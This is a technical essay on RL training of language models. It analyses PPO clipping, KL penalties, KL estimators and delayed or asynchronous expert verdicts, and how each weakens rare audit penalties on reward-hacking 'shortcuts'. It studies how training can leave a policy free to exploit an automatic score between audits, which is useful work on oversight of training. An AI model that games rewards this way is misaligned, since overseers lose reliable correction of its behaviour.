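Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, build the cap from the probability ratio ρ, the sample's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the program sampled it. For a sample with advantage A, the program maximizes the average of

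min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where clip replaces ρ with the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A common choice is ε = 0.2, which sets the limits at 0.8 and 1.2. Language-model programs usually compute a ratio for each token, but the examples below treat an output as a single action unless they mention tokens.

Since ∇ρ = ρ·∇log π, each sample contributes one of two gradients:

| Advantage | ρ below 0.8 | ρ between 0.8 and 1.2 | ρ above 1.2 |
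|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | ρ·A·∇log π | ρ·A·∇log π | 0 |
| Negative | 0 | ρ·A·∇log π | ρ·A·∇log π |

A sample's gradient disappears only when its probability ratio has already moved past the limit in the direction that its advantage favors. On the first step every ratio is 1, so the gradient is A·∇log π, which is linear in the advantage. An unbiased advantage therefore gives an unbiased update on that step, and clipping can introduce bias only on later steps.

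Trainers have good reason to keep the cap. Schulman and colleagues compared methods on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the cap set at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without any limit. The second average was negative because the unlimited version ended up far worse than a random policy on one task.

### One sample over several passes

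Suppose a policy with a single parameter takes the shortcut half the time, and the program makes repeated passes over one audited shortcut with a learning rate of 0.01. The table shows the probability ratio for three penalty sizes.

| Advantage | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 4 passes | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.80, after about 42 passes |
| −20 | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.804 | 0.76, after 5 passes |
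| −200 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54, after 1 pass |

The cap limits how far the probability moves but does not change the advantage. A larger penalty reaches the limit sooner, but its gradient then becomes zero, just as a smaller penalty's does. The penalty of −200 moves the probability further here only because its first step overshoots the limit. With a learning rate of 0.0001, it would match the top row exactly and stop at 0.80.

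### One audit against 99 unaudited outputs

At p = 0.01, each audited shortcut has to cancel the rewards of about 99 unaudited ones. Suppose 100 shortcuts are all different texts with equal probabilities, one of them is audited, and every sample reaches its limit. The audited shortcut falls to 0.8 times its old probability and each of the others rises to 1.2 times its own, so their total probability grows by about 20%. In a real network the texts share parameters, so the first large step against the audited shortcut also makes the others less likely. But once the audited shortcut passes its limit, only the others still have a gradient, and it pushes the shortcuts' probabilities back up.

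At the opposite extreme, all shortcuts share one ratio, as in the one-parameter policy. With the earlier rewards of 1, −199 and 0.5 as advantages, a moderate-sized batch with an audited shortcut moves the policy from 50% shortcuts to about 40%, and a batch without one moves it to about 60%. The two changes in the parameter are equal and opposite, so the average direction depends only on which kind of batch is more common. Most batches contain an audit only when each has at least 69 shortcuts, or 693 at p = 0.001. Raising the penalty does not change these numbers. After enough passes, PPO behaves much like the rule that uses only the sign of the gradient.

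Updates on other samples can also move a shortcut's probability ratio past a limit. If the ratio has fallen to 0.7, the average update over audits should be 0.7 · (−1) = −0.7 times ∇log π. But PPO drops the audited penalty and keeps the unaudited reward, so the average is 0.99 · 0.7 · 1 = +0.69 times ∇log π. PPO therefore pushes a policy that has begun to avoid the shortcut back toward it for the rest of the batch.

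GRPO uses the same cap, but it first divides by the group's standard deviation, which usually removes information about how large a rare penalty was. Clipping therefore matters most in training programs that preserve this information.

### Where the cap does not act

The program checks the ratio before each step but does not limit the size of the step. A penalty of −200 can therefore overshoot the cap and keep some of its extra effect, as in the table, though such large jumps also make training unstable.

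If the program takes only one step per batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping adds no bias. A single pass over the batch does not guarantee this. If the program splits 1,024 outputs into eight smaller batches and takes a step on each, the policy has already changed by the time it reaches the second, so the ratios can differ from 1.

Even the first ratio can differ from 1 if the program uses different software for sampling and for computing gradients. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, compared such software on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with identical weights. With 16-bit (BF16) arithmetic for sampling, about 12% of sampled tokens had a ratio more than 0.05 away from 1. With 8-bit weights, 10.7% were more than 0.2 away, so PPO could clip about one token in ten before any learning.

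When the advantage is negative, PPO does not cap probability ratios above 1.2. If an audited shortcut has become five times as likely since sampling, its gradient is 5 · (−199) = −995 times ∇log π. This correction is in the right direction, but it can dominate the batch's gradient.

### Learning from random rewards

Clipping may also give training a direction when the rewards contain none. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics with GRPO, but replaced the usual reward with a random one that was 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the answer. An expert who gave every output the same positive verdict and audited half of them would produce the same rewards, apart from a constant factor that GRPO removes. The true gradient is zero in both cases, so the experiment isolates the effect of audit noise.

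Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Rewarding only one answer in a thousand also raised accuracy eventually. Llama and OLMo models mostly failed to improve. The Qwen model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and its answers with code were right much more often than those without. Random rewards increased the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

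Shao and colleagues attribute this bias to clipping. Under random rewards the advantages average to zero, so without clipping the expected gradient is zero. With clipping, only negative advantages count once a token's probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and only positive ones count once it falls below 0.8 times that value. On average, this pushes the probability back toward its old value. The upper limit affects unlikely tokens more than likely ones. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit it, which is impossible, but a token at 0.02 hits it at 0.024. Clipping therefore limits how much unlikely tokens can gain and reinforces behavior that was already likely.

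To test this, they removed the effect of clipping in three ways. One was to delete clipping from the code, and the other two each changed a different batch size so that each batch got one gradient step. None of these reliably improved accuracy over 650 steps. But the runs with clipping deleted varied widely, and some reached high accuracy by chance. The runs with changed batch sizes took only an eighth as many gradient steps. The results therefore support the explanation but don't rule out others.

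In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model could do this for any problem. The researchers then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards gave unstable training with no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly made the model worse. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the prompt format, since the untrained model scored far better without its official chat template.

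Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They repeated the Qwen training several times with nearly the same settings but a different prompt. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Random rewards also improved a distilled Llama model, which had no known contamination. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, but its gradients exploded around step 150.

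The improvement without clipping is strong evidence that clipping isn't necessary for the gains. The factor of 17 is weaker evidence, because it compares absolute sizes. The unclipped part averages to zero, so its sum over n steps grows roughly with √n, while the sum of a consistent bias grows with n. A bias one seventeenth as large that always pointed the same way would add up to the same size after about 17², or 290, steps.

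Chen and colleagues propose instead that stronger models benefit more because random rewards harmfully mislabel fewer of their answers. But in their theoretical model, the correct answers in a group still receive an average advantage of zero, so their explanation accounts better for steadier training in strong models than for improvement.

Contamination and clipping could also explain partly different things. Clipping could be what strengthens a model's old habits, and contamination could be why strengthening them raises a test score. The abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, as revised in February 2026, keeps the clipping explanation, while *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review of noisy rewards, still treats the question as open. The dispute is about how large the clipping bias is and what it causes. The formula implies that the bias exists, and Chen and colleagues themselves found that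 clipping made outputs less varied under random rewards.

### How large the bias can be

Wu and Xu derive a bound for a related update, which multiplies each sample's gradient by a clipped ratio:

clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A · ∇log π.

For a single token, the exact ratio would give an unbiased gradient. Clipping it adds a bias of at most

A_max · L · E[ max(|ρ − 1| − c, 0) ],

where A_max is the largest absolute advantage and L is the greatest length of ∇log π. Only the part of a ratio beyond the limits contributes. If 1% of tokens have a ratio of 1.5, the others stay within the limits and c = 0.2, the average is 0.003. The bound is then 0.006·L for advantages up to 2 and 0.6·L for advantages up to 200.

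This is a worst case, in which the largest advantages fall on the tokens with the most extreme ratios. Random audits alone do not cause this. The update is linear in the advantage A, so if the ratio does not depend on the audit, the average update over audits equals the update under full auditing with the same clipped ratios. The ratio starts to depend on the audit after the first step, when the penalty on an audited output has lowered that output's ratio.

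In Wu and Xu's engine comparison, ignoring the mismatch in one BF16 setup gave a bias of 3.1% of the gradient's size, and multiplying by ratios clipped at c = 0.2 reduced it to 0.05%. With 8-bit weights, the same correction reduced the bias only from 11.4% to 5.5%. They used advantages between −1 and 1, looked only at the first token of each answer and did no training, so their figures don't cover rare large penalties.

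Removing the cap allows a different error to grow. The exact correction for a token is the product of its own ratio and the ratios of all the tokens before it, but PPO uses only the token's own ratio. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, measured this error in a model with four possible tokens and outputs of six tokens, small enough to compute every gradient exactly. After a large change in the policy, with a reward that depended only on the last token, PPO's average update had a cosine of 0.20 with the true gradient, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

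Siboni left clipping out of this calculation, so the missing ratios caused the whole error. Including the full product removed the bias, but the squared error in the estimated improvement was about ten times PPO's. Raising the product to the power of 0.25 increased the cosine to 0.53 and reduced the squared error by about a third. In scheduling tasks, the correction helped only when the program reused early batches heavily, and it was useless or harmful where clipping already limited the error. With rare audits, the noise from a full product would multiply the noise from dividing by p.

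### Other ways to limit the ratio

The table compares variants of the cap for a shortcut that is audited with probability p = 0.01 and has a reward of 1 if unaudited and −199 if audited. Each number is the average factor that multiplies ∇log π, assuming the ratio does not depend on the audit.

| Method | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 1.25 | ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ratio, no clipping | −0.70 | −1.25 | −5.00 |
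| PPO with limits of 0.8 and 1.2 | +0.69 | −2.49 | −9.95 |
| Upper limit raised to 1.28 | +0.69 | −1.25 | −9.95 |
| Dual clipping at 3 | +0.69 | −2.49 | 0 |
| Clipped weight that keeps the gradient | −0.80 | −1.20 | −1.20 |

DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can increase more. In the audit-only case, this also gives a rare good verdict more effect. But it makes rare penalties less effective, because unaudited shortcuts can now raise the probability ratio further, while audited ones still stop lowering it at 0.8. In the one-parameter example, a batch would need 88 shortcuts instead of 69 for the average update to have the right direction.

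Dual clipping removes the gradient of a sample with a negative advantage once its ratio exceeds a second limit, such as 3. This prevents a single penalty from dominating a batch, but it also discards the penalty when the shortcut has become much more likely. The next batch can penalize the shortcut only if it contains another audited example.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) gives a whole output one ratio, the geometric mean of its tokens' ratios. When each token has its own ratio, an output's probability can change a great deal before every token reaches its limit. If ten tokens' ratios fall to 0.8 and the rest stay at 1, the output's probability falls to 11% of its old value. A sequence-level limit has to be much tighter, for example 0.0003 on either side of 1. With that limit, a penalized output of 200 tokens stops at about 94% of its old probability, and one of 2,000 tokens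 at about 55%. The stopping point therefore depends on the output's length, but still not on the size of the penalty.

Some earlier variants change the limit or what happens beyond it. *An Adaptive Clipping Approach for Proximal Policy Optimization* (Chen and Peng, 2018) adapts the cap to the importance of each state. *Proximal Policy Optimization Smoothed Algorithm* (Zhu and Rosendo, 2020) replaces the flat region beyond the limit with a curve and reports better, steadier results on simulated control tasks. It compares the curve with a "rollback" version that reverses the gradient beyond the limit. If a penalty pushed the probability ratio below 0.8, rollback would pull it back toward 0.8, removing the one way in which PPO lets a very large penalty lower the probability further than a small one.

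The last row of the table is CISPO, which uses the clipped ratio as a fixed weight and never sets the gradient to zero. It is the only variant in the table that keeps the right sign at all three ratios. Over several passes the ratios come to depend on the audits, but the damage is limited. Even if every audited shortcut has a weight of 0.8 and every unaudited one a weight of 1.2, the average is 0.01 · (−199) · 0.8 + 0.99 · 1.2 = −0.40, which still discourages the shortcut. However, a penalty of −200 can keep moving the policy on every pass, so the trainer has to limit that movement in another way, such as by using smaller steps or fewer passes.

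## KL penalties and their controllers

Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch, but over thousands of batches it can still end up far from the model that training started with. Many programs limit this total movement with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ],

where E is an average over outputs of the current policy π, and π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The divergence is zero when both models assign the same probabilities. If the reference takes the shortcut half the time and the policy takes it 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.1·log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) = 0.37.

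Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted the penalty from the reward. An output with reward r received

R = r − β·log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ),

where β is the weight of the penalty. The penalty kept outputs varied and kept the policy in the range where the learned reward model was reliable. The logarithm is a sum over tokens, so programs usually spread the penalty over the tokens and add the reward at the end, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. GRPO instead puts an estimate of the KL directly into the loss, the quantity that the program minimizes.

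### A fixed weight

With a fixed β, training maximizes J − β·KL instead of J. The best policy for a prompt is then proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). In the shortcut example, the true value is −1 for taking the shortcut and 0.5 otherwise. If β is 1.5 and the reference policy takes the shortcut half the time, the odds of a shortcut are exp(−1.5/1.5) = 0.37, so the trained policy ends up taking it 27% of the time. The trainer chose this compromise explicitly by setting β, and full auditing would not change it.

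Spot-checking adds no bias here, because the penalty doesn't depend on the audit and the reward still enters linearly:

E[ (A·r/p − β·log(π/π_ref)) · ∇log π ] = E[ (r − β·log(π/π_ref)) · ∇log π ].

The exponential appears only in the solution, where it applies to the average reward and not to each recorded one.

In the audit-only case, a KL penalty makes the division by p matter even if p is the same for every output. Leaving out the division shrinks the reward but not the penalty. At p = 0.01, this is like making β a hundred times larger. Likewise, a trainer who divides all rewards by 14 also needs to divide β by 14 to keep the same balance between reward and penalty. Whitening a reward that already includes the KL term rescales both parts by the same factor, but that factor depends on the audits in the batch.

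### A weight that follows the measured KL

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore set a target KL and let a controller adjust the weight:

e = clip( (KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β·(1 + 0.1·e).

The KL penalty's weight rises when the policy is too far from the reference and falls when it is too close. The weight changes by at most 2% per update, so it takes at least 35 updates to double.

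Suppose a trainer uses this controller in the shortcut example. The target KL is 0.11, which is the KL of a policy that takes the shortcut in 27% of its outputs, and β starts at 1.5. The audit probability is 0.0001, so only about one in 70 batches of 512 outputs contains a penalty.

1. A batch with an audited shortcut cuts the share of shortcuts from 27% to 10%. The KL jumps from 0.11 to 0.37.
2. The KL is now more than three times the target, but the controller caps the error at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. It rises by another 2% after every batch that leaves the KL above 0.13.
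3. The next batches contain no penalties, so the automatic score and the KL term both push the policy back toward the shortcut. If the KL stays above 0.13 for 35 batches, β doubles to 3. At that weight, even full auditing would leave 38% shortcuts.
4. Once shortcuts exceed 27%, the KL is below the target and β falls. The KL measures distance and not direction, so it doesn't reach 0.11 again until the policy takes the shortcut 73% of the time. If no penalty arrives for long enough, β falls to 0.5 and the policy settles there. With β fixed at 1.5, it would have stopped at 58%.

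The weight β and the policy are therefore both correlated with past audits, so the average of β times the KL gradient no longer equals the average β times the average gradient. For example, suppose the policy spends half its time at 10% shortcuts with β = 2 and half at 60% with β = 1. The KL term pushes toward the shortcut with a strength of 0.198·β in the first state and away from it with a strength of 0.097·β in the second. On average, it pushes toward the shortcut with a strength of 0.149, twice the 0.075 that a constant weight of 1.5 would give.

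More frequent audits and slower controllers make these swings smaller. OpenDILab's *kl controller* multiplies the weight by 1 + e·(steps/horizon), so a longer horizon reduces the effect of each jump. Faster rules are riskier. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, PPO's original adaptive version doubled or halved β to keep the KL near its target, so a single audited update could double it. verl still includes Ziegler and colleagues' controller, but a fixed β avoids the problem.

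### Rewards inside an exponential

Some methods compute an exponential of each recorded reward. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives the general formulas. If μ is the policy that generated the outputs and f(y) is an output's reward or advantage, the best policy under a KL penalty toward μ is

π*(y) = μ(y)·exp( (f(y) − c)/β ), with c = β·log E[ exp(f/β) ].

The average is over outputs of μ, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Advantage-weighted regression, for example, aims at this policy by imitating sampled outputs, each weighted in proportion to exp(f/β).

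Zhang assumes that the reward is a fixed function of the prompt and the output. A spot-checked reward is random, and the exponential is strongly convex. With a verdict of 1, p = 0.01 and β = 1, the weight should be e¹ = 2.7. Its average is instead

0.01·e¹⁰⁰ + 0.99·e⁰ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁴¹.

In practice, one audited output with a good verdict would outweigh everything else in the batch. The normalizer fails too. If every verdict is 1, c should be 1, but the formula gives about 95.

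Penalties have the opposite problem because a weight can't fall below zero. Auditing 1% of the shortcuts therefore can't remove more than 1% of their total weight, however large the penalty. In the mixed case, a shortcut should have a weight of e⁻¹ = 0.37, but its average weight is 0.99·e¹ = 2.69. Careful work has a weight of e^0.5 = 1.65, so training favors the shortcut. Careful work gets the higher weight only if β exceeds about 51, but at that β even the correct formula would change the odds of a shortcut by only 3%.

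Zhang's own method avoids the exponential. It takes the logarithm of the formula for π*, which gives β·log(π*/μ) = f − c, and fits the policy to this equation by least squares. It treats c as a free constant, for which the best value is

c = E[f] + β·KL(μ‖π).

This is linear in the reward, and so is the gradient of the fit. Random audits make the squared error much larger, but the extra error doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so the expected gradient is unchanged. Zhang shows that an earlier method, REBEL, is a version of this regression that compares two outputs at a time using the difference between their rewards, which is also linear.

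### When the pull toward the reference fades

A KL penalty might seem to protect against a rare, very large update by gradually pulling the policy back. Che and colleagues prove that this pull can disappear when the policy needs it most. Suppose a behavior has probability P, set by a parameter v through the logistic curve, and the reference has the values P₀ and v₀. If the behavior is worth m more than the alternative, the two gradients with respect to v are

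- reward: P·(1 − P)·m
- KL(π‖π_ref): P·(1 − P)·(v − v₀).

Both contain the factor P·(1 − P), which approaches zero as the behavior becomes rare, while the distance v − v₀ grows only logarithmically. The opposite divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference's outputs, and its gradient, P − P₀, does not approach zero as the behavior becomes rare. The table gives the strength of each pull for P₀ = 0.5 and m = 1.

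| P | Reward | KL(π‖π_ref), with β = 1 | KL(π_ref‖π), with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000014 | 0.50 |

Che and colleagues observed this in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the scoring rule that penalizes wrong answers and gives 0 for declining. On 500 questions that the model could mostly answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1 to at most 0.008 within ten steps. It was still right 94–97% of the time when forced to answer. After the collapse, the gradients of the reward and the KL penalty were both practically zero.

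In a control run, the researchers removed the effect of rewards on the questions the model usually got wrong, and the median stayed at 1. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

The collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average and the questions share parameters, so that penalties on hard questions also discourage answers to easy ones. The researchers built their training data to meet the first condition. They prove that a policy with a separate parameter for each prompt does not collapse.

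Language models share parameters across prompts, so a verdict divided by a small p can lower the probability of many related behaviors at once. If a useful behavior becomes very rare as a result, the usual KL penalty will restore it only slowly.

### Estimators with the wrong gradient

A program can't sum over every possible output, so it estimates the KL from the sampled ones. With ℓ = log(π/π_ref), the common estimators are

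- K1 = ℓ
- K2 = ℓ²/2
- K3 = π_ref/π − 1 + ℓ.

The K1 and K3 estimators equal the true KL on average, and K3 is usually less noisy. But Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that an unbiased estimate can have a biased gradient. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each output and how often each output occurs. The gradient includes only the change in the estimates if the estimator is in the loss, and only the change in how often outputs occur if it is in the reward.

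The gradient of K1 itself averages to zero, so K1 gives the correct gradient when placed in the reward but applies no penalty on average when placed in the loss. K3 in the loss gives the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), which is the intended divergence with its arguments swapped. K2 is a biased estimate of the KL, but in the loss it gives the correct gradient for a single choice.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested four of these combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics. The table shows the results next to the average gradient for a policy that produces 10% shortcuts and a reference that produces 50%. Since training lowers the penalty, a negative gradient moves the policy back toward the reference.

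| Estimator and place | Average gradient (correct value −0.198) | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | −0.198 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | +0.202 | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | −0.400 | Stable |
| K2 in the loss | −0.198 | Not tested |

In this example, K3 in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference, which fits the collapse that Shah and colleagues saw at every β they tried. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, but K1 in the reward did better. With β = 0.05, it gave Qwen average scores that were 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside the training data.

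The choice matters less when the policy stays close to the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a small KL and found similar results with K3 and the correct gradient. The results differed clearly when they trained a model of the same size to imitate a much larger one. They also point out that a token-by-token loss ignores how an early token affects the KL of later ones, so even K2 gives only part of the gradient for a long output.

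None of these estimators uses the reward, so for a given policy their bias is the same at every audit probability. But K3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, has the accidental benefit that its average gradient doesn't vanish when a behavior becomes rare. That gradient is noisy, however. At P = 0.001 and P₀ = 0.5, nearly all of it comes from one output in a thousand, which has a weight of π_ref/π = 500, much like a rare audit with a weight of 1/p.

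*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open language model, attributes noisy updates and unstable training to these unbounded weights. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) likewise found severe gradient spikes with K3 and stable training with K2. DeepSeek corrects the gradient for each token by multiplying K3 by the probability ratio between the current and sampling policies before differentiating, but this also restores the divergence whose pull fades. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of K3 with the gradient of K2, though K2's gradient also becomes biased once the policy moves away from the one that produced the samples.

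### Training without a KL term

Many trainers now omit the KL penalty. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* sets β to 0 by default and describes this as common practice, and verl does not include the penalty in the reward by default. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. Shah and colleagues also got better results with smaller weights, and they got their best results on a code-reasoning task without a penalty.

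A KL penalty only limits how far a bad reward can move the policy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge and recommends improving the reward itself, which is also the purpose of audits.

The evidence for keeping the KL penalty comes from conditions closer to rare audits. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without the penalty when the reward was sparse and came only at the end. That penalty used the recent sampling policy as its reference and mainly stabilized repeated passes over the same batch. Shah and colleagues found that when training on outputs from older policies was unstable without a penalty, either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilized it.

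In the mixed case, a fixed penalty also limits how far the policy drifts between audits toward behavior the dense reward favors. In the shortcut example, nothing stops the policy from approaching 100% shortcuts without a penalty or an audit. When audits are rare, a small fixed β is therefore a better default than an adaptive weight or no KL term.

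## Expert verdicts that arrive late

An expert may need hours or days to reach a verdict, and by then the policy has changed. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an essay on supervising AI systems that take many actions, distinguishes two limits on human oversight. Throughput is the number of verdicts a fixed budget buys, and latency is the time each verdict takes to arrive. Random audits solve low throughput but don't reduce latency. A large team of experts could judge every output and still return each verdict after the policy that produced the output has changed.

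### Learning from an older policy's outputs

Ordinary training has a milder form of this problem. Some answers take much longer to write than others, and waiting for the slowest one leaves processors idle. In asynchronous training, some processors keep writing outputs with a recent copy of the policy while others update the current one. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a language model, describes using this method for coding and search tasks. In a comparison in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026), an update took 26 seconds with asynchronous training and 97 seconds without it.

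At 26 seconds per update, a verdict that takes eight hours arrives about 1,100 updates late, and one that takes a day about 3,300. The trainer could pause until the verdicts arrive, but would then make only one round of updates per day. Otherwise it has to train on outputs that the current policy might no longer produce.

Off-policy correction makes this possible. Let μ be the older policy that wrote the output, π the current policy, and ρ = π(y)/μ(y) the probability ratio. If the program multiplies each spot-checked reward by ρ, the expected gradient is

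E[ ρ · (A·r/p) · ∇log π(y) ] = Σ μ(y) · (π(y)/μ(y)) · r(y) · ∇log π(y) = ∇J.

The audit probability cancels as before, and so does μ. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin et al., 2026) notes that the corrected gradient stays unbiased however long the delay is. This requires the older policy to give some probability to every output that the current one can write, and the program to treat ρ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient.

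Suppose the policy took the shortcut half the time when it wrote the outputs and now takes it 10% of the time. With true values of −1 for the shortcut and 0.5 for careful work, the correct gradient is −0.135. The ratios are 0.2 for shortcuts and 1.8 for careful work, and weighting the old outputs by them gives exactly −0.135. Without the ratios, the gradient is −0.475.

Leaving out the ratios can also reverse the gradient's direction. Adding 2 to every reward should have no effect, but it changes the uncorrected gradient to +0.325 because ∇log π averages to zero only over the current policy's own outputs. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) calls this effect drift. It pulls the current policy toward the older policy where the average advantage is positive and pushes it away where the average is negative.

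### Two weights multiplied together

An audited output now has weight ρ/p. Over all outputs, this weight averages 1 and its square averages E[ρ²]/p. A batch of N outputs is therefore equivalent to roughly N·p/E[ρ²] audited outputs from the current policy. This number is called the effective sample size.

Long outputs make this much worse, because ρ is the product of the ratios of all the tokens. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) gives the example of tokens that are each 1.1 times as likely as before. The product is 2.6 after 10 tokens and 13,780 after 100. At p = 0.01, the combined weights are 260 and about 1.4 million.

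Suppose instead that the logarithm of each token's ratio follows an independent normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then E[ρ²] is e^(0.0025·T) for an output of T tokens. At p = 0.01, an expert audits about 100 of 10,000 outputs. These audits are equivalent to about 61 audits of fresh outputs if each output has 200 tokens, and to less than one if each has 2,000.

Many programs therefore weight each token by its own ratio, as PPO does. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this doesn't correct for the probability of the preceding text. Suppose the first token of a 200-token shortcut commits the policy to the shortcut and has a ratio of 0.2, while the other 199 tokens have a ratio of 1. Every token should have a weight of 0.2/0.01 = 20, but with separate ratios only the first does, and the others each get 100. According to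 the verl guide, the bias from token-level ratios can grow with the square of the output's length.

### What truncation and masking discard

Programs usually limit large ratios by truncation or masking. Truncation lowers every ratio above a threshold to the threshold, and masking removes the token or output whose ratio is too large. Typical thresholds are 1.5 to 5 for tokens and 2 to 10 for whole outputs.

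Suppose the policy took the shortcut 5% of the time when it wrote the outputs and now takes it 50% of the time, so shortcuts have a ratio of 10. The program applies the automatic score to fresh outputs immediately, which contributes +0.125 to the gradient, and adds the expert's average penalty of −2 when the verdicts arrive.

| Treatment of the ratio | Gradient from late penalties | Total gradient |
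|---|---|---|
| Full ratio of 10 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| Truncated at 2 | −0.1 | +0.025 |
| Masked above 2 | 0 | +0.125 |

Both limits make training favor the shortcut. They weaken the penalty most for behavior that the policy adopted while the expert was working, and they would weaken it by the same amount if the expert audited every output. The trainer should still apply the limit to ρ before dividing by p, because a limit of 2 on the combined weight ρ/p would reduce the weight of even an output with a ratio of 1 from 100 to 2.

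A limit on the whole output's ratio also removes long outputs more often than short ones. In the example with token ratios of 1.1, a threshold of 5 keeps the 10-token output and rejects the 100-token one. The verl guide warns that a model trained this way learns mostly from short answers. It describes a filter based on the geometric mean of the token ratios. This filter treats all lengths alike, but it still only discards outputs.

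He et al. limit a group's average ratio instead of each output's ratio. If the average exceeds the limit, they multiply every weight in the group by the same factor, which preserves the direction of the group's gradient. In the example, a group of 8 with one shortcut has an average ratio of 1.71. With a limit of 1.2, the shortcut keeps 70% of its weight, compared with 20% when its own ratio is truncated at 2. For fixed policies, the bias disappears as groups grow, because the average ratio approaches 1.

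### The same weights in different software

Even without a delay, the ratio can differ from 1 when one program writes the text and another computes the gradients. Training software and fast inference software such as vLLM add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they assign different probabilities to the same token. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens that one program gave a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) likewise reports differences that are small on average but in rare cases extreme. The other requests in a batch can also affect a token's probability. When Wu and Xu ran prompts alone and in batches of 50, the most likely next token differed for 1% of the prompts.

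Truncated ratios can correct part of this mismatch. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that these ratios stabilized training even when the inference software used heavily rounded weights. *Beyond Precision* (2026) describes other experiments in which truncation and masking sometimes only delayed the collapse.

Li, Zhou and Lan separate the two causes by computing a third probability, using the old weights in the training software. In their experiments with small Qwen3 models, rounding to 8 bits caused a steady error of about 0.02 per token in the log probability. The error from old weights grew a hundredfold within 40 updates.

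The two errors also need different corrections. One correction subtracts the average of ∇log π under the inference software, which removes the drift. With rounded weights, this gave the smaller model 46.5% accuracy on arithmetic puzzles, the same as training without a mismatch. With old weights, it gave 12.2%, and adding truncated ratios raised this to 32.0%.

When verdicts are late, the trainer should save the probability that the inference software assigns to each token as it generates the token. The old weights may be gone when the verdict arrives, and recomputing the probabilities in the training software would miss the inference software's rounding error. The saved probabilities must also come from the distribution the software sampled from, after applying any rule that excludes unlikely tokens.

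### How much delay training tolerates

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured when old data makes training fail. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using GRPO with its usual clipping and no further correction for delay. They copied the current weights to the inference software every 8, 16 or 32 updates and tested each interval with four learning rates. The table shows the update at which the reward collapsed, which was the same for both models.

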